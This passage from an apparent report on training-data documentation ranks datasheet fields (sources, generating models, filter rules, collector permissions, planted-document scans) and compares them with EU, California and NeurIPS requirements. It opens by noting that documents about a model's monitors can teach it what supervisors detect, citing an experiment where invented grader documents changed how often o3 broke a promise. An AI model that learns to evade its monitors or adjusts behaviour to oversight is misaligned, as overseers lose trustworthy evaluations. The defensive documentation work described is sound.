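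A narrower concern is documents about the model's own monitors or tests, which could teach a model what its supervisors can detect. The closest evidence is the experiment in which invented documents about a grader changed how often OpenAI's o3 broke a promise. A collector with access to its operator's internal files could pick up real documents of this kind. Operators can put a unique string in every such document and have software search each batch for it. The search would miss paraphrases and leaked copies without the string, so someone still has to judge the results of a broader topic search.

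### Ranking the fields

The ranking below scores each field from 1 to 3 on harm, difficulty of recovery, and ease of checking. A field scores 3 for harm if a wrong entry could hide serious injury to people or a dangerous trait in the model, and 2 if the route to harm is less direct or the evidence for it is weaker. It scores 3 for difficulty of recovery if nobody could reliably reconstruct the entry later, and 3 for ease of checking if an auditor with the log and the files can verify most of the entry with software.

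Each field's priority is its score for harm multiplied by its score for difficulty of recovery. When two fields tie, the one that is easier to check ranks higher, because an auditor gains more from an entry that is practical to verify. The scores are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections, and no study has tested them.

| Rank | Field | Harm if wrong | Difficulty of recovery | Priority | Ease of checking |
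|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source, retrieval time and hash of every item | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2= | Model, version and prompts behind each machine-written item | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 2= | Filter rules and number of rejects for each | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | Collector's permissions and the test files it opened | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Personal data found and legal basis for keeping it | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
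| 6 | Result of scans for planted documents | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 7= | Overlap with test questions | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7= | Hazardous text still in the dataset | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | Text about AI evaluation and oversight | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Known biases and unsuitable uses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The source field matters most, partly because it helps with several hazards. Auditors can use it to trace other planted documents from one they have found, show that an item came from a benchmark's website, or identify which pages to delete after a complaint. The generating model and the filter record tie for second, because errors in either can hide a dangerous trait or capability, and auditors can't determine either from the finished files.

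A safety specialist might reasonably prefer a different top three: planted documents, hazardous text and personal data. Those fields describe the harm itself, while a web address or a model's name is only a clue. Readers can also use a result like "no backdoors found" immediately, but someone has to investigate a manifest with ten million lines before they can learn much from it.

That ranking is better for an auditor who has a finished dataset and a week to examine it. The auditor should scan for direct harm first, whatever the datasheet contains. But a datasheet also determines what later auditors can find out. If the collector gets the amount of hazardous text wrong, anyone with the files can measure it again with a better tool, but if it omits the generating model, no later tool is likely to identify the version and prompt. The auditor also needs the top three fields to interpret a scan,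 because it finds individual items and the auditor then has to work out where they came from and how many similar ones the filter missed.

The order depends on how the scores are combined. Adding all three scores instead of multiplying two would keep the source field first but move the collector's permissions up to share second place. An operator whose collector can read benchmarks or internal safety documents should probably treat the permissions field as equally important.

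### What laws and conferences ask for

Authors often leave fields blank when documentation is voluntary, but two laws and one conference rule now require some of the ranked fields. A researcher has also proposed adding security questions to datasheets.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. They have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets a minimum for what they disclose. The requirement has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the requirement. Lucaj and colleagues observe that the template concentrates on where data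 came from and whether rights holders had reserved their rights.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers details such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the collection period, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

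NeurIPS requires eight responsible-AI fields in 2026 dataset submissions: limitations, biases, sensitive information, use cases, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets and the activities that produced the data. NeurIPS warns that missing answers may be grounds for rejection. Its automatic validator checks only whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete.

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes adding four questions to the standard datasheet: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, whether its makers took measures against attacks, whether there is a list of known attacks and malicious access, and whether security updates will follow. Appel acknowledges that public answers could help attackers, and that people who lack the information might fill in something false.

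The table compares all four with the six highest-ranked fields.

| Field | EU template | AB 2013 | NeurIPS 2026 | Appel's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, time and hash of every item | Main datasets and largest web domains | Sources or owners of datasets, in summary | Source datasets | No |
| Generating model, version and prompts | Names of models, but not prompts | Only whether there is synthetic data | Yes, in the detailed guidance | No |
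| Filter rules and number of rejects | General measures against illegal content; no counts | Cleaning steps and their purpose; no counts | Filtering steps; no counts | Measures against attacks; no counts |
| Collector's permissions and test files opened | No | No | No | No |
| Personal data and legal basis | Use of data from users | Whether there is personal information | Both | No |
| Scans for planted documents | No | No | No | Partly |

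The generating model is the best covered of the top three fields. None of the four covers the source and hash of every item, the number of items each filter rejected, or the collector's permissions. These omissions are understandable because the two laws aim mainly to inform the public and copyright holders, and the NeurIPS fields suit datasets that people assembled. The EU's emphasis on illegal content also leaves a gap for hazardous knowledge that is legal, such as some virology papers.

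An operator can fill these gaps without publishing everything. Reject counts take one line per rule and reveal little to an attacker, so they can go in the public datasheet. A full list of sources may be too long to publish, and details of the scans could help someone evade them. The operator can give both to an auditor in confidence and publish only a hash of the source list, so the auditor can match the list to the public datasheet.
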